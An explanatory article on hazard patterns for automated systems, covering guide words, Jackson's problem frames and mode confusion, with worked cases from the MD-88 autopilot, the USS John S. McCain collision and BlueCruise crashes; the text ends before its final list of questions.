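# Hazard patterns for automated systems: mode changes, mistaken identity and other recurring classes of failure

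## What a hazard pattern is

A hazard pattern is a reusable description of how systems with a given structure become dangerous. It contains roles, which an analyst fills with the parts, states and people of a particular system. Engineers who design an automated car, a warehouse robot or a railway signalling system must find the ways it could hurt someone before they can guard against them, and many of those ways recur across industries. For example, an airliner's autopilot and a car's lane-keeping system share almost no parts, but the person in charge of either can be wrong about which mode it is in. A pattern keeps only what such cases have in common, so that design teams can check new systems against it.

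Engineers have no agreed name for hazard patterns and no standard catalogue of them. Related terms include "concerns" in research on software requirements, "guide words" and "generic failure modes" in hazard studies, and "hazard contribution modes" in work on machine-learned components. The terms are not exact synonyms, but engineers use all of them to apply knowledge of what went wrong on one project to others.

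### The basic terms

Safety vocabulary is not fully settled. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, complained that key terms vary between industries, between standards within one industry, and between Europe and the United States. Jochumsson, Hänninen and Saadatmand, in *A Modular Hazard Ontology Based on IEC61508*, tried to clear up the same ambiguity among the fields that apply IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

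*An Ontological Interpretation of the Hazard Concept for Safety-Critical Systems* (Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues, 2017) compares three well-known definitions of "hazard". The safety researcher Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. The US military standard MIL-STD-882 counts any real or potential condition that can cause injury or damage, and the railway standard EN 50129 counts any condition that could lead to an accident. The wet floor under a robot could be a hazard under either standard, but Leveson's definition treats it as part of the environment. Her definition is more useful to designers because they can change the robot but usually not the floor. The first row of the table uses her definition.

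| Term | Meaning | Example: a robot that carries shelves through a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings | The robot is moving too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover |
| Accident | An unintended event, or sequence of events, that causes death, injury or damage | The robot hits a worker who is kneeling in the aisle |
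| Cause | An event or condition that brings the hazard about | A technician enters the wrong speed limit |
| Failure mode | One particular way in which a component stops doing its job | The wheel sensor reports half the true speed |
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the designers intend an automated system to operate | Dry, level indoor floors, with only trained staff in the aisles |
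| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The manufacturer's argument, from brake tests and site surveys, that the robot can share aisles with trained staff |

Every cause has an earlier cause, so the analyst has to decide how far back to go. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a train runs past a red signal towards a road crossing because the driver failed to slow down, and the driver failed to slow down because of strong sunshine. Machines also sometimes operate outside their operational design domain. The University of York's guidance on automated driving lists this among the sources of deviation that an analysis must consider, along with design errors and failed interactions between the vehicle and its driver. If a forklift driver sends the warehouse robot up a wet loading ramp, the brake tests no longer apply, even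 though no component has broken.

### The parts of a pattern

While sorting 45 hazard descriptions from an industrial passenger-train project, Zhou and colleagues noticed a pattern shared by two hazards that the project's analysts had listed separately, "object on the track, when train is approaching" and "train getting stuck on the line". Both involve a mover, an obstacle and a collision, but the train is the mover in the first and the obstacle in the second. Zhou and colleagues call this sort of likeness a "known hazard pattern" and propose that analysts look for new hazards by trying the same object in different roles. They present this as a belief, which they illustrate with the train data but did not test.

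To be useful to an analyst, a pattern needs five parts: the structure it applies to, the roles, the deviation from intended behaviour, the conditions under which harm follows, and the questions the analyst must answer. Here is the mover and obstacle case in that form, extended from trains to any machine that drives itself.

| Part | Mover and obstacle |
|---|---|
| Structure | A controller drives a heavy body along a path that other bodies can enter; it senses the path ahead and commands the brakes |
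| Roles | Mover, obstacle, path, sensor, controller, brake, and the person or thing at risk, which may be the mover, the obstacle or something aboard either |
| Deviation | The mover keeps approaching a place that an obstacle occupies, because the stop command is missing, late or too weak |
| Conditions for harm | The remaining distance is shorter than the stopping distance; the mover has enough energy to injure or damage; the obstacle does not get out of the way |
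| Questions | What can enter the path, and can the sensor detect all of it? How long is the stopping distance with the heaviest load on the worst floor? Can the mover itself become an obstacle to something else? What happens if no stop command comes? |

The structure line needs the most care because it determines which systems the pattern fits. The software engineer Michael Jackson provides a good model for it with the "problem patterns" in *Problem frames and software engineering* (2005). Each problem pattern specifies the parts of the world that the software deals with, the kind of thing each part is, the events and states that neighbouring parts share and which part controls them, and the parts that the requirement constrains.

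Jackson sorts the parts into three kinds. Causal parts, such as a motor, follow physical laws. Lexical parts, such as a stored map, consist of data. People are "biddable", meaning that a designer can instruct them but cannot compel them. These distinctions matter when an analyst decides which part fills a role. A brake and a supervisor might each be "what stops the robot", but they fail in very different ways. A designer can still rely on people's physical limits. *Problem Analysis and Structure*, an earlier paper by Jackson, gives the example of a steel press whose start button is six feet from the hammer, so the operator cannot press the button while holding a hand under the hammer.

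The conditions for harm are where the arithmetic comes in. If the robot travels at speed v, if t is the delay between the obstacle's appearance and the moment the brakes bite, and if the brakes then slow the robot at a steady rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose a system is moving at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 1 metre before braking and 2 metres while braking, so it needs 3 metres to stop. It will hit a stationary obstacle that appears closer than that.

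Zhou and colleagues use an example from the train project to explain why conditions should be recorded separately, even when the harm is as obvious as a collision. The phrase "train getting stuck on the line" omits the second train. On a line that carries only one train, a stuck train may not be a hazard, so a team that copies the phrase alone into its next project may record a hazard that doesn't exist there.

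The questions also help check whether the analyst has picked the right pattern. In *Problem Frame Patterns*, Wirfs-Brock, Taylor and Noble (2006) rewrote five of Jackson's problem classes as patterns. They point out that an analyst who chooses the wrong pattern soon finds that some of the descriptions it calls for make no sense and that others, plainly necessary, are missing. Similarly, someone who tries the mover and obstacle pattern on a robot arm bolted to a bench will get stuck at "path" and should probably look for a different pattern.

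### Guide words

The deviation line uses guide words, which are generic words for ways of going wrong. Analysts apply them to each function or flow of a system in turn. The practice comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical process industry in which a team works through a plant's design drawings. The University of York names HAZOP as one of the two methods that analysts of automated driving most commonly use.

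Software failures need different words from pipework failures. The Safety Critical Systems Club, an association for people who work in system safety, publishes a catalogue that classes hazardous software failures as omission, commission, early, late or value. These classes apply to the warehouse robot's stop command as follows.

- Omission: a worker is in the aisle and no command comes.
- Commission: a command comes that nothing called for, and the robot brakes hard in an empty aisle and sheds its load.
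- Early: the command comes before it should, and the robot halts under a fire door instead of beyond it.
- Late: the command comes half a second after it should, and at 2 metres per second the robot has gone another metre.
- Value: the command comes on time with the wrong content, for instance half the braking force.

Pumfrey concluded that guide words matter most as discussion starters, and that a team must be free to interpret them in new ways. He reached this view while developing SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a software version of HAZOP. He began with a fairly large set of tightly defined guide words, which he and four others applied to part of an aircraft's electronics that handled testing and maintenance data. Team members kept finding deviations that fitted none of the definitions, so they had to stop to revise the table of guide words and then go back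 over pages they had already finished. They also argued over whether an "undetectable" failure was one that nobody could detect in principle or one that the actual design would miss. By the end they wanted only the six basic failure classes the table was based on.

The trial covered only seven data flows in two days, and the team spent much of that time discussing the method itself. Still, the complaint is practical and plausible. Pumfrey also worries that analysts who have ticked off every guide word may conclude that they have thought of everything.

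A guide word supplies only the deviation in a pattern. "Late" applies to a stop command, a dose of insulin and a level-crossing barrier, so it cannot prompt anyone to ask whether the mover might become an obstacle. A pattern prompts that more specific question, but it doesn't fit most of the systems that "late" fits. Pumfrey's experience suggests that specificity can go too far, and a pattern with twenty narrowly defined roles would probably annoy its users as much as his first table annoyed his team.

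### Two hard cases

"Battery fire" has almost no content as a hazard pattern, though it appears on many hazard lists because almost anything with a large lithium battery can catch fire. The only role in the phrase is the battery. It includes no deviation, nobody near the fire, and nothing connecting the battery to the rest of the machine. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with "harmful chemicals" in the train project. That entry gave a source of harm but no victim and no way for the victim to come into contact with it, and they judged such entries no help in working out safety requirements. They also first check whether a description refers to a situation or an event. A fire is an event, so by that test "battery fire" is an accident mislabelled as a hazard, as "fall from moving train" was in the train project.

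"Battery fire" can become a hazard pattern if we add a structure, such as a charger, a battery, a monitor that cuts off the current, and people who sleep in the same building. We can then identify these roles in a real system and ask what cuts the current if the monitor itself has lost power. The answer would be different for a parked delivery robot and an electric bus in a depot under flats. Without this structure, the phrase is still useful as a reminder on a checklist.

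"The software is wrong" fails for the opposite reason, because it is too broad. It is true of nearly every program and applies to any structure, and it doesn't help an analyst find hazards because it doesn't specify a deviation. Even a guide word is more useful, since "the stop command is late" gives the analyst a delay to measure. A description can therefore be too thin or too broad to count as a pattern, and the practical test is whether it raises a question whose answer could differ between two systems.

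### Other things that resemble a pattern

Most safety-critical projects keep a hazard log. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the usual contents as accidents, hazards, causes, a risk analysis and possible mitigations. An entry in the warehouse robot's log might record that the robot can approach the packing area at 2 metres per second, that workers kneel there, how likely and how severe a collision would be, and that the team has capped the speed. These details all concern one machine in one place, whereas a pattern can't include a risk estimate. Risk combines how often an accident happens with how bad it is, and neither can be estimated until an analyst has filled the pattern's roles.

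Hazards also differ from failures, though people confuse the two and so expect a hazard pattern to list the ways in which components break. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, describe a mobile robot that has no function for stopping early when obstacles move. It can kill someone while every component works as built. They concede that one might call the missing function a design fault, but no part has failed. A failure can also endanger nobody, as when a wheel sensor fails while the robot is switched off in its charging bay. Component failure modes belong in a pattern as possible causes of the deviation, and some patterns need none.

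A test scenario is narrower still because it fixes the values. For example, the robot travels at 2 metres per second on a dry floor, a worker steps out four metres ahead, and the robot must stop short of the worker. By the arithmetic above, it should stop after three metres and pass. Passing doesn't show whether the robot would stop in time for a worker who steps out two metres ahead. A team can derive hundreds of scenarios from one pattern, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

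The word "pattern" is the term most likely to confuse a reader of the research literature, because in safety engineering it normally means a solution. Gleirscher and Kugele's survey uses it throughout for general solutions to problems that recur when engineers build safety-critical systems and argue that those systems are safe. The "safety patterns" in *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (2020) are protective designs, such as a watchdog or a safety monitor. Safety argument patterns, which the Safety Critical Systems Club credits Tim Kelly with pioneering, are reusable outlines for parts of a safety case. One entry in the Club's catalogue, "Absence of Late Hazardous Failure Mode", outlines an argument that a particular software component is free of a hazard of the "late" type. An engineer uses it after the team has dealt with the late stop command and has to justify the claim. A hazard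 pattern is used much earlier, before anyone has noticed that a late stop command matters.

### Jackson's concerns

For patterns of problems rather than solutions, the fullest account is Jackson's. His "problem frames" are classes of simple software problem, such as making a piece of equipment behave in a required way, keeping a display in line with some part of the world, or editing a document. Every frame shares one basic obligation, which Jackson writes as

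S, W ⊨ R.

S is the specification of the machine's behaviour, W describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does, and R is the requirement, the result the customer wants in the world. The symbol between them means that if S and W both hold, R must hold too. For the warehouse robot, S might be "begin full braking within half a second when an obstacle comes within three metres". W would include a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared, and R would be "stop before reaching the obstacle". The stopping distance is then at most 1 + 2 = 3 metres, which is just enough. If a wet floor halves the braking, the stopping distance grows to 1 + 4 = 5 metres. The software still meets its specification, but the robot hits the obstacle because W was false. Many hazards have this form, and testing the software against S will not reveal them.

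Besides this obligation, each frame raises what Jackson calls concerns, which are recurring difficulties that developers must settle in a given kind of software problem. The concerns he names include initialisation, breakage, reliability and identities. Another is information deficit, which arises when a machine has to display something that it cannot sense directly at that moment. The information may have been available earlier, or the machine may have to build it up from everything that has happened since it started. The developer has to find a way to provide it.

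Concerns are useful because different kinds of problem raise different ones. Jackson notes that document editing raises neither information deficit nor breakage, the concern about damaging equipment with a bad sequence of commands. A developer who recognises the kind of problem therefore knows which concerns to check. Jackson thinks that many of the computer failures documented in P. G. Neumann's Risks forum happened because developers lacked this knowledge. He argues that the mistakes look obvious afterwards, but that the developers were doing what engineers call radical design, working on a kind of system that had no settled practice for avoiding such mistakes.

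A concern becomes a hazard pattern, and helps with a hazard analysis, only once the conditions for harm are added. Jackson's frames cover software in general, and most unmet concerns just waste a little of somebody's time. In one of his examples, a display in a hotel lobby shows where the lifts are, and if it is out of date, a guest waits longer than expected. The same concern applies to a display used by a person steering a robot from another room, but there an out-of-date display could get someone killed.

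Jackson also writes that the abstract features of a problem class cannot finally determine how much a given concern matters, and that deciding this takes knowledge, experience and judgement from a particular kind of design work. The same is very likely true of hazard patterns. A team that has already put ten robots into warehouses will know which questions under "mover and obstacle" need a week of measurement and which need five minutes, while a team on its first robot will have to find out.

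## Mode changes and mode confusion

A mode is a state that determines how a system interprets inputs and which behaviour it follows. The warehouse robot might have an automatic mode, in which it drives its own route, and a manual mode, in which a supervisor steers it with a joystick. Modes let designers fit many functions onto a few controls, but the same push on the joystick has different effects at different times, and the person holding it has to keep track of the current mode.

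Mode confusion was a problem in text editors, where one key can serve several functions, long before it was a problem in cars. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) cites 1980s research on editors and dates the strong interest in automated driving to the past decade. Some of the best-documented cases come from airline cockpits. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) links several fatal crashes to problems between flight crews and their automation.

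### Four problems with modes

"Mode confusion" can mean almost anything that goes wrong around a change of mode. Four of these problems should be distinguished because they need different remedies.

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode. Suppose the robot is driving towards someone, and the supervisor pulls the joystick back to reverse it. That would work in manual mode, but in automatic mode the joystick only sets the cruising speed, so the robot slows a little and keeps driving towards the person.

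Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in. It often leads to mode errors, but each can occur without the other. A supervisor who wrongly thinks the robot is in manual mode but doesn't touch the joystick for ten minutes makes no mode error in that time. Another supervisor may know the robot is in automatic mode and still pull back the joystick out of habit.

A mode change can be dangerous even when everyone knows which mode the robot is in. If the robot stops braking for obstacles the moment it switches to manual, and the supervisor needs a second and a half to pick up the joystick, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres with nobody in control of the brakes. The designer has to keep the automatic braking on until the supervisor is ready, because a clearer display wouldn't help.

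Two machines can also hold different records of the mode. The warehouse's fleet software may list the robot as paused and send a cleaning machine into its aisle while the robot is driving. The two can collide even if no person is mistaken about either machine. Rushby suspects a small-scale case of this mismatch in one model of an aircraft's controls, where a push-pull button stays in or out even when the autopilot's setting changes.

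In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, a study of drivers on a Swedish highway, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) extend "mode confusion" to drivers who are unsure what their role is, and even to drivers who know the mode but don't behave as it requires. One of their examples is a driver who knows that the car allows hands-off driving but keeps holding the wheel. This broad definition suits a survey of all the problems drivers have better than it suits a hazard analysis, because a better mode display doesn't help someone who already knows the mode.

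### Design features that mislead operators

In 1997 Leveson and colleagues listed six kinds of design feature that make mode confusion more likely. Their list built on studies of pilots by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. An analyst can look for these features in a specification before anyone has operated the machine. Rushby describes Leveson's working list as still evolving, with about 15 items.

Two of the examples below come from BlueCruise, Ford's system for automated steering and speed control. It has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required one for other roads. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the details. The autopilot of the MD-88, an airliner, also comes up again below.

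| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interpretation error | The machine gives an input a meaning that the operator did not intend, or the operator misreads a display | Someone types a word into a text editor that is in command mode, and the editor runs the letters as commands |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The same function behaves differently in situations that look alike to the operator | BlueCruise's cruise control can brake for a stationary car at 60 mph but, by design, does not do so at 70 mph |
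| Indirect mode change | The mode changes although the operator gave no command to change it | A driver in hands-free BlueCruise accelerates past 80 mph, and the car switches to the hands-required mode |
| Operator authority limit | The machine ignores or overrides a command in some modes | The warehouse robot ignores the joystick during an emergency stop, so the supervisor cannot back it off someone's foot |
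| Unintended side effect | An action with one purpose also changes something else | In the test car that Kim and colleagues used, a driver who held the accelerator down to go faster also switched the automation off |
| Lack of feedback | The operator gets no clear sign of the mode or of a change in it | When the MD-88's autopilot drops its altitude limit, the only sign is that a display window goes blank |

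A feature on this list isn't necessarily a mistake. Ford told the NTSB that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph because its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers surrounding traffic. But the owner's manual doesn't mention the limit, so a driver who has watched the car slow down behind a stopped queue at 50 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 70.

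The categories also overlap. The long press on the accelerator is a side effect, but one could equally call it an indirect mode change. Pumfrey's team lost a lot of time to similar disputes over guide words. An analyst who has found the accelerator problem doesn't need to decide which category it belongs to.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's idea of it

A list of features depends on a careful reader, but Rushby proposed a way to have a computer do part of the work. He starts from the observation that operators predict what a machine will do using a simplified picture of it, which psychologists call a mental model. An analyst can write both the machine and the mental model as state machines, meaning sets of states with rules for how each event changes the state. The computer then feeds the same events to both and checks whether they ever diverge.

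Write d for the state of the device, m for the state of the mental model, and e for an event, such as a button press or the aircraft's arrival at a set height. Each event moves the device from d to D(d, e) and the mental model from m to M(m, e), so the pair moves together:

(d, m) → (D(d, e), M(m, e)).

The analyst also writes a condition A(d, m) that is true when d and m agree. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads from the starting pair to a pair for which A is false.

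The condition is necessary because a mental model should have fewer states than the device. A pilot doesn't need to know every internal step of an autopilot to fly with it, and several device states may correspond to a single state in the pilot's mental model. A difference in detail is harmful only when it leads the pilot to predict the wrong behaviour.

If both machines have a finite number of states, a computer can examine every pair of states that any sequence of events can reach. It begins at the starting pair, tries every event, records each new pair, and repeats this from each new pair until it finds no more. Engineers loosely call this model checking. When the program finds a disagreement, it prints the events that led there, so the designer can see what to fix.

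The usual alternative is to put test pilots in a simulator. They are far more realistic than a state machine, but they can fly only a limited number of missions, which cover a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby cites experience from computer hardware and communication protocol design, where engineers generally find more faults by exploring a simplified model completely than by exploring the real system partially. He offers the method as a supplement to simulator trials.

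### The MD-88 altitude case

His worked example is one of five cases in a NASA study in which a crew strayed from its assigned altitude. In the study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The MD-88's autopilot has a "pitch mode" that determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a rate the pilot has set, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. Separately, the pilot can arm "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen height. If capture is not armed, an aircraft in either climbing mode keeps climbing.

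A fourth pitch mode levels the aircraft off smoothly. The autopilot enters it automatically as the aircraft nears the chosen height, and at the same moment disarms capture, because the levelling-off mode should stop the aircraft at that height. But if the pilot then selects a different pitch mode, the levelling-off stops, and with capture already disarmed, nothing limits the climb. The cockpit labels do little to distinguish the two, since capture is "ALT" and the levelling-off mode is "ALT CAP".

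In the simulator, the crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically switched to its levelling-off mode, and the window that had shown "ALT" went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, now with no altitude limit.

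The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at full climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while an altitude warning sounded. The captain was wrong about the cause, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: the pitch mode, which has four values, and whether capture is armed. He described the pilot's mental model with just one, whether an altitude limit is in force. The limit turns on when the pilot arms it, and turns off when the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot presses the button again. This model leaves out the levelling-off mode, which a pilot might well know about but regard as an internal detail of how the limit works.

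The two agree when

limit in force ⇔ (capture armed, or pitch mode = levelling off).

The program took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time to find this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture | Limit, in the pilot's mind | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | Off | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Armed | On | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen height | Levelling off | Off | On | Yes |
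| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | On | No |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already found the same flaw by manually searching a formal description of the autopilot for indirect mode changes. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude.

Rushby applied Leveson and Palmer's repair to his model and ran the search again. This time it found that if the pilot selects altitude hold while capture is armed, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still expects the limit to apply. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, though they had warned that their repair might upset other parts of the design. Rushby changed altitude hold so that it suspended capture instead of disarming it. The next run found that if the pilot presses the capture button a second time to cancel capture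 after levelling-off has begun, capture disarms but the aircraft still levels off.

He fixed this last problem by making the autopilot ignore the button during levelling-off, and the program then found no more errors. It explored seven states rather than all eight combinations of the four pitch modes with capture armed or disarmed, because after the repairs the autopilot can no longer be levelling off with capture disarmed.

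The drawback of the final repair is that it imposes an operator authority limit, one of the six features on Leveson's list. A pilot who wants to cancel the level-off has to select another pitch mode before pressing the button. Rushby chose this repair for its simplicity and says the best one isn't obvious. The search can show that a design matches a certain mental model, but a design team still has to decide whether the aircraft should behave that way.

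He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the limit in the pilot's mental model. As expected, the search then found many errors. He then assumed that a light shows whether capture is armed and that the pilot looks at it before every action. With this check, the pilot's mental model was correct after every action the pilot took.

The method needs a description of the machine's modes, a plausible mental model and a condition that defines when the two agree. The description can leave out a great deal. The MD-88 model contains no altitudes, because it only matters whether the aircraft is near its chosen height. Rushby suggests getting the mental model from training materials or human factors specialists, and he admits he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot. A loose description may also produce physically impossible sequences, in which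 case the analyst has to add detail and run the search again. The technique was already used beyond toy examples in the 1990s. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) was part of a NASA programme that applied formal methods to flight-deck automation.

Rushby's model mostly leaves out attention and memory. It cannot represent a pilot who is too busy to look at a display or who recalls the rules of a different aircraft. It also has no clock, which matters here because the captain's hand reached the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read the blank window. A pilot who checks the light before every action is safe in the model, but a real pilot could glance at the light, start to move, and act on information that had just gone out of date.

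### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On the morning of 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was heading for the port of Singapore at 18 knots and overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

One sailor at the main steering station, the helm, was handling both the steering and the throttles. According to the magazine Professional Mariner, the commanding officer wanted two people to share the work so that neither would be overwhelmed in such a busy waterway. He ordered the crew to move throttle control to the neighbouring console, the lee helm, and leave steering at the helm. Everyone who heard the order then had reason to think the helmsman was still steering.

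While carrying out the order, the crew made two changes that nobody had ordered. They accidentally sent the steering to the lee helm as well, and they separated the throttles, as Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* records, so that the port and starboard engines no longer responded to a single control.

The helmsman reported a loss of steering. His own controls had stopped working, but he was wrong about the reason. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a summary of the findings, states that steering was available throughout. The ship's electrical, mechanical and hydraulic equipment did not contribute to the accident, according to the conclusions reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The rudder would have responded to the lee helm, although nobody had meant to transfer control there.

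The bridge team was therefore responding to a breakdown that had not happened. The two throttles were at different settings, so the engines pushed unevenly. Anyone who thought the throttles were still coupled would have expected one adjustment to slow both sides. Aft steering, a separate control position, then briefly applied a lot of port rudder. According to the NTSB, the helmsman's inability to hold course, the uneven thrust and the port rudder together brought the destroyer into the tanker's path.

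According to the engineering publication GlobalSpec, the collision happened about three minutes after the report of lost steering. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The Navy's inquiry, covered in The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017), also found confusion over who had control of the helm.

In the state-machine method, the device and each person's mental model both have a variable for the station that controls the steering. After the transfer, the device's variable was at "lee helm" and the helmsman's was still at "helm". An analyst could have found this mismatch with a very small model, provided that it included what the Navy calls backup manual mode, which the steering system was running in. The NTSB found that this mode removes a safeguard against accidental transfer, so a model of the normal mode alone would have shown nothing wrong.

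The design was only part of the cause. The title of the NTSB's summary puts training, bridge procedures and oversight first. The agency also concluded that the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, and in August 2019 officials announced that the Navy would replace them with mechanical controls on its destroyers.

### Handover in partly automated driving

The same questions now arise in cars, whose drivers have far less training than a ship's crew. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Many new cars have several modes, so a driver's duties can change more than once in a trip.

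The NTSB's 2026 report covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using hands-free BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night. Investigators combined data from the cars' recorders with images from the driver-monitoring cameras, and they re-enacted part of the Philadelphia case in a similar car.

In San Antonio, on 24 February 2024, the car was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, on 3 March, the car was doing 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it struck the first of two stopped cars. Two people died. The Philadelphia driver was under the influence of alcohol and probably looking at her phone, so that crash is weak evidence about handover itself.

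The San Antonio data are more informative. One of the two sets of records that the car sent to Ford covers about ten minutes of the trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. During those ten minutes, the car switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it went from hands-free to hands-required and displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. Both times the sensors detected his hands within two seconds.

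The driver received no such message when responsibility for braking passed to them. Above 65 mph the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, and the separate emergency braking system did not detect a hazard. The car stayed in hands-free mode until the impact, even though only the driver could have prevented it.

In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and between these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car covered about 167 metres in that time. BlueCruise warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so the system rated him attentive. The second set of records, which ends six seconds before the crash, shows that the system had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road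 for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already rewards a stricter rule. It expects a system to detect when a driver looks away from the road for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look back at the road resets the count. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system also add up short glances, and that US regulators require this in all new Level 2 cars.

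On the available evidence, the San Antonio crash appears closer to an unsafe transition than to mode confusion, because the driver had to avoid the Honda himself when he was not watching the road. He seems to have known the mode, since he told police at the scene that BlueCruise had been on. The agency attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and found that both drivers were familiar with the system. However, the evidence is incomplete because the module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected saved nothing from the crash.

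Kim and colleagues observed drivers losing track of the mode. In September 2022 they had 16 people each drive a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a trained driver hidden in the back seat was in control. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and included roughly eight minutes of Level 3 and four takeovers. All the participants regularly drove with adaptive cruise control.

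Some drivers switched Level 2 off without meaning to, and some were unsure which mode they were in. Others lost track after leaving Level 3, when the driver has to know both that the old mode has ended and how much of the driving the new one leaves to them. The car's Level 2 mode could also mislead drivers because it stopped steering when it could no longer detect the lane markings but continued to control the speed.

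With 16 people and no control group, the study can show that ordinary drivers make these errors on a real road, but not how often. The participants were also being observed in an unfamiliar car, after only a short introduction like one a dealer might give. Practice might reduce such errors, though the San Antonio driver's habits suggest that it can also lead drivers to trust the system too much.

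### Is mode confusion just operator error?

A sceptic could object that mode confusion is just human error. The MD-88 captain turned the wheel, the McCain's crew pressed the wrong control, and a better-trained person might have done neither.

The best argument for the concept of mode confusion is that analysts can use it to find problems before anyone makes a mistake. The pilot in Rushby's basic model never forgets anything and never presses a button by accident. Each action is reasonable given what the pilot thinks the autopilot will do, yet a search of the model finds a path to an unlimited climb. Investigators assign "operator error" after an accident, and that label doesn't help anyone search a specification for problems.

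Mode errors also vary with the design. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when the level of automation alternated during a drive than when they had partial automation only. In a survey of owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which the NTSB cites, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment that design matters, because different brands may attract different drivers. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, trace mode errors to designers who concentrate on what the software computes and on problems inside the computer.

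Kim and colleagues list several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. But instructors have to decide what to teach, and they can get a list by comparing a state machine of the operator's mental model with one of the automation. Rushby suggests checking the mental model of pilots who fly one Airbus type against the autopilot of another to see what a conversion course should cover.

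A more serious version of the objection is that nobody can observe a mental model directly, so an investigator who invents one after an accident can label almost any mistake mode confusion. The remedy is to write the model down from the training material before looking for problems, and to drop the label when the evidence points to another cause, as it does in San Antonio. Kim and colleagues' broad definition makes this harder, because it would exclude few mistakes in an automated car.

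### The pattern written out

Mode confusion and its relatives fit the five-part form used for the mover and obstacle. The first four parts are as follows.

| Part | Mode change |
|---|---|
| Structure | An operator and a machine share control of something that can do harm; the machine has at least two modes, and a command, an outside event or a fault can change the mode |
| Roles | Operator, machine, old mode, new mode, trigger, indicator, the controls whose effect depends on the mode, the thing under control, and any second person or machine that relies on the mode |
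| Deviation | After the change, the operator or a second machine still works from the old mode; or everyone knows the new mode, but for a time nobody has effective control |
| Conditions for harm | What the operator does next, or fails to do, is safe in the supposed mode and unsafe in the actual one; harm arrives before anyone can notice and correct the mismatch |

The last condition is again a matter of arithmetic. If people need a time n to notice the mismatch and a time c to correct it, and the situation becomes irrecoverable after a time h, the mismatch is dangerous when

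n + c > h.

On the McCain, h was at most about three minutes, and the crew spent that time on the wrong problem. At 4,000 feet per minute, the MD-88 would descend the last thousand feet in 15 seconds. A designer can shorten n with a better indicator, shorten c with a simpler way back to the old mode, or lengthen h by slowing the machine down during the change.

The fifth part is a set of questions, which the analyst puts to each transition:

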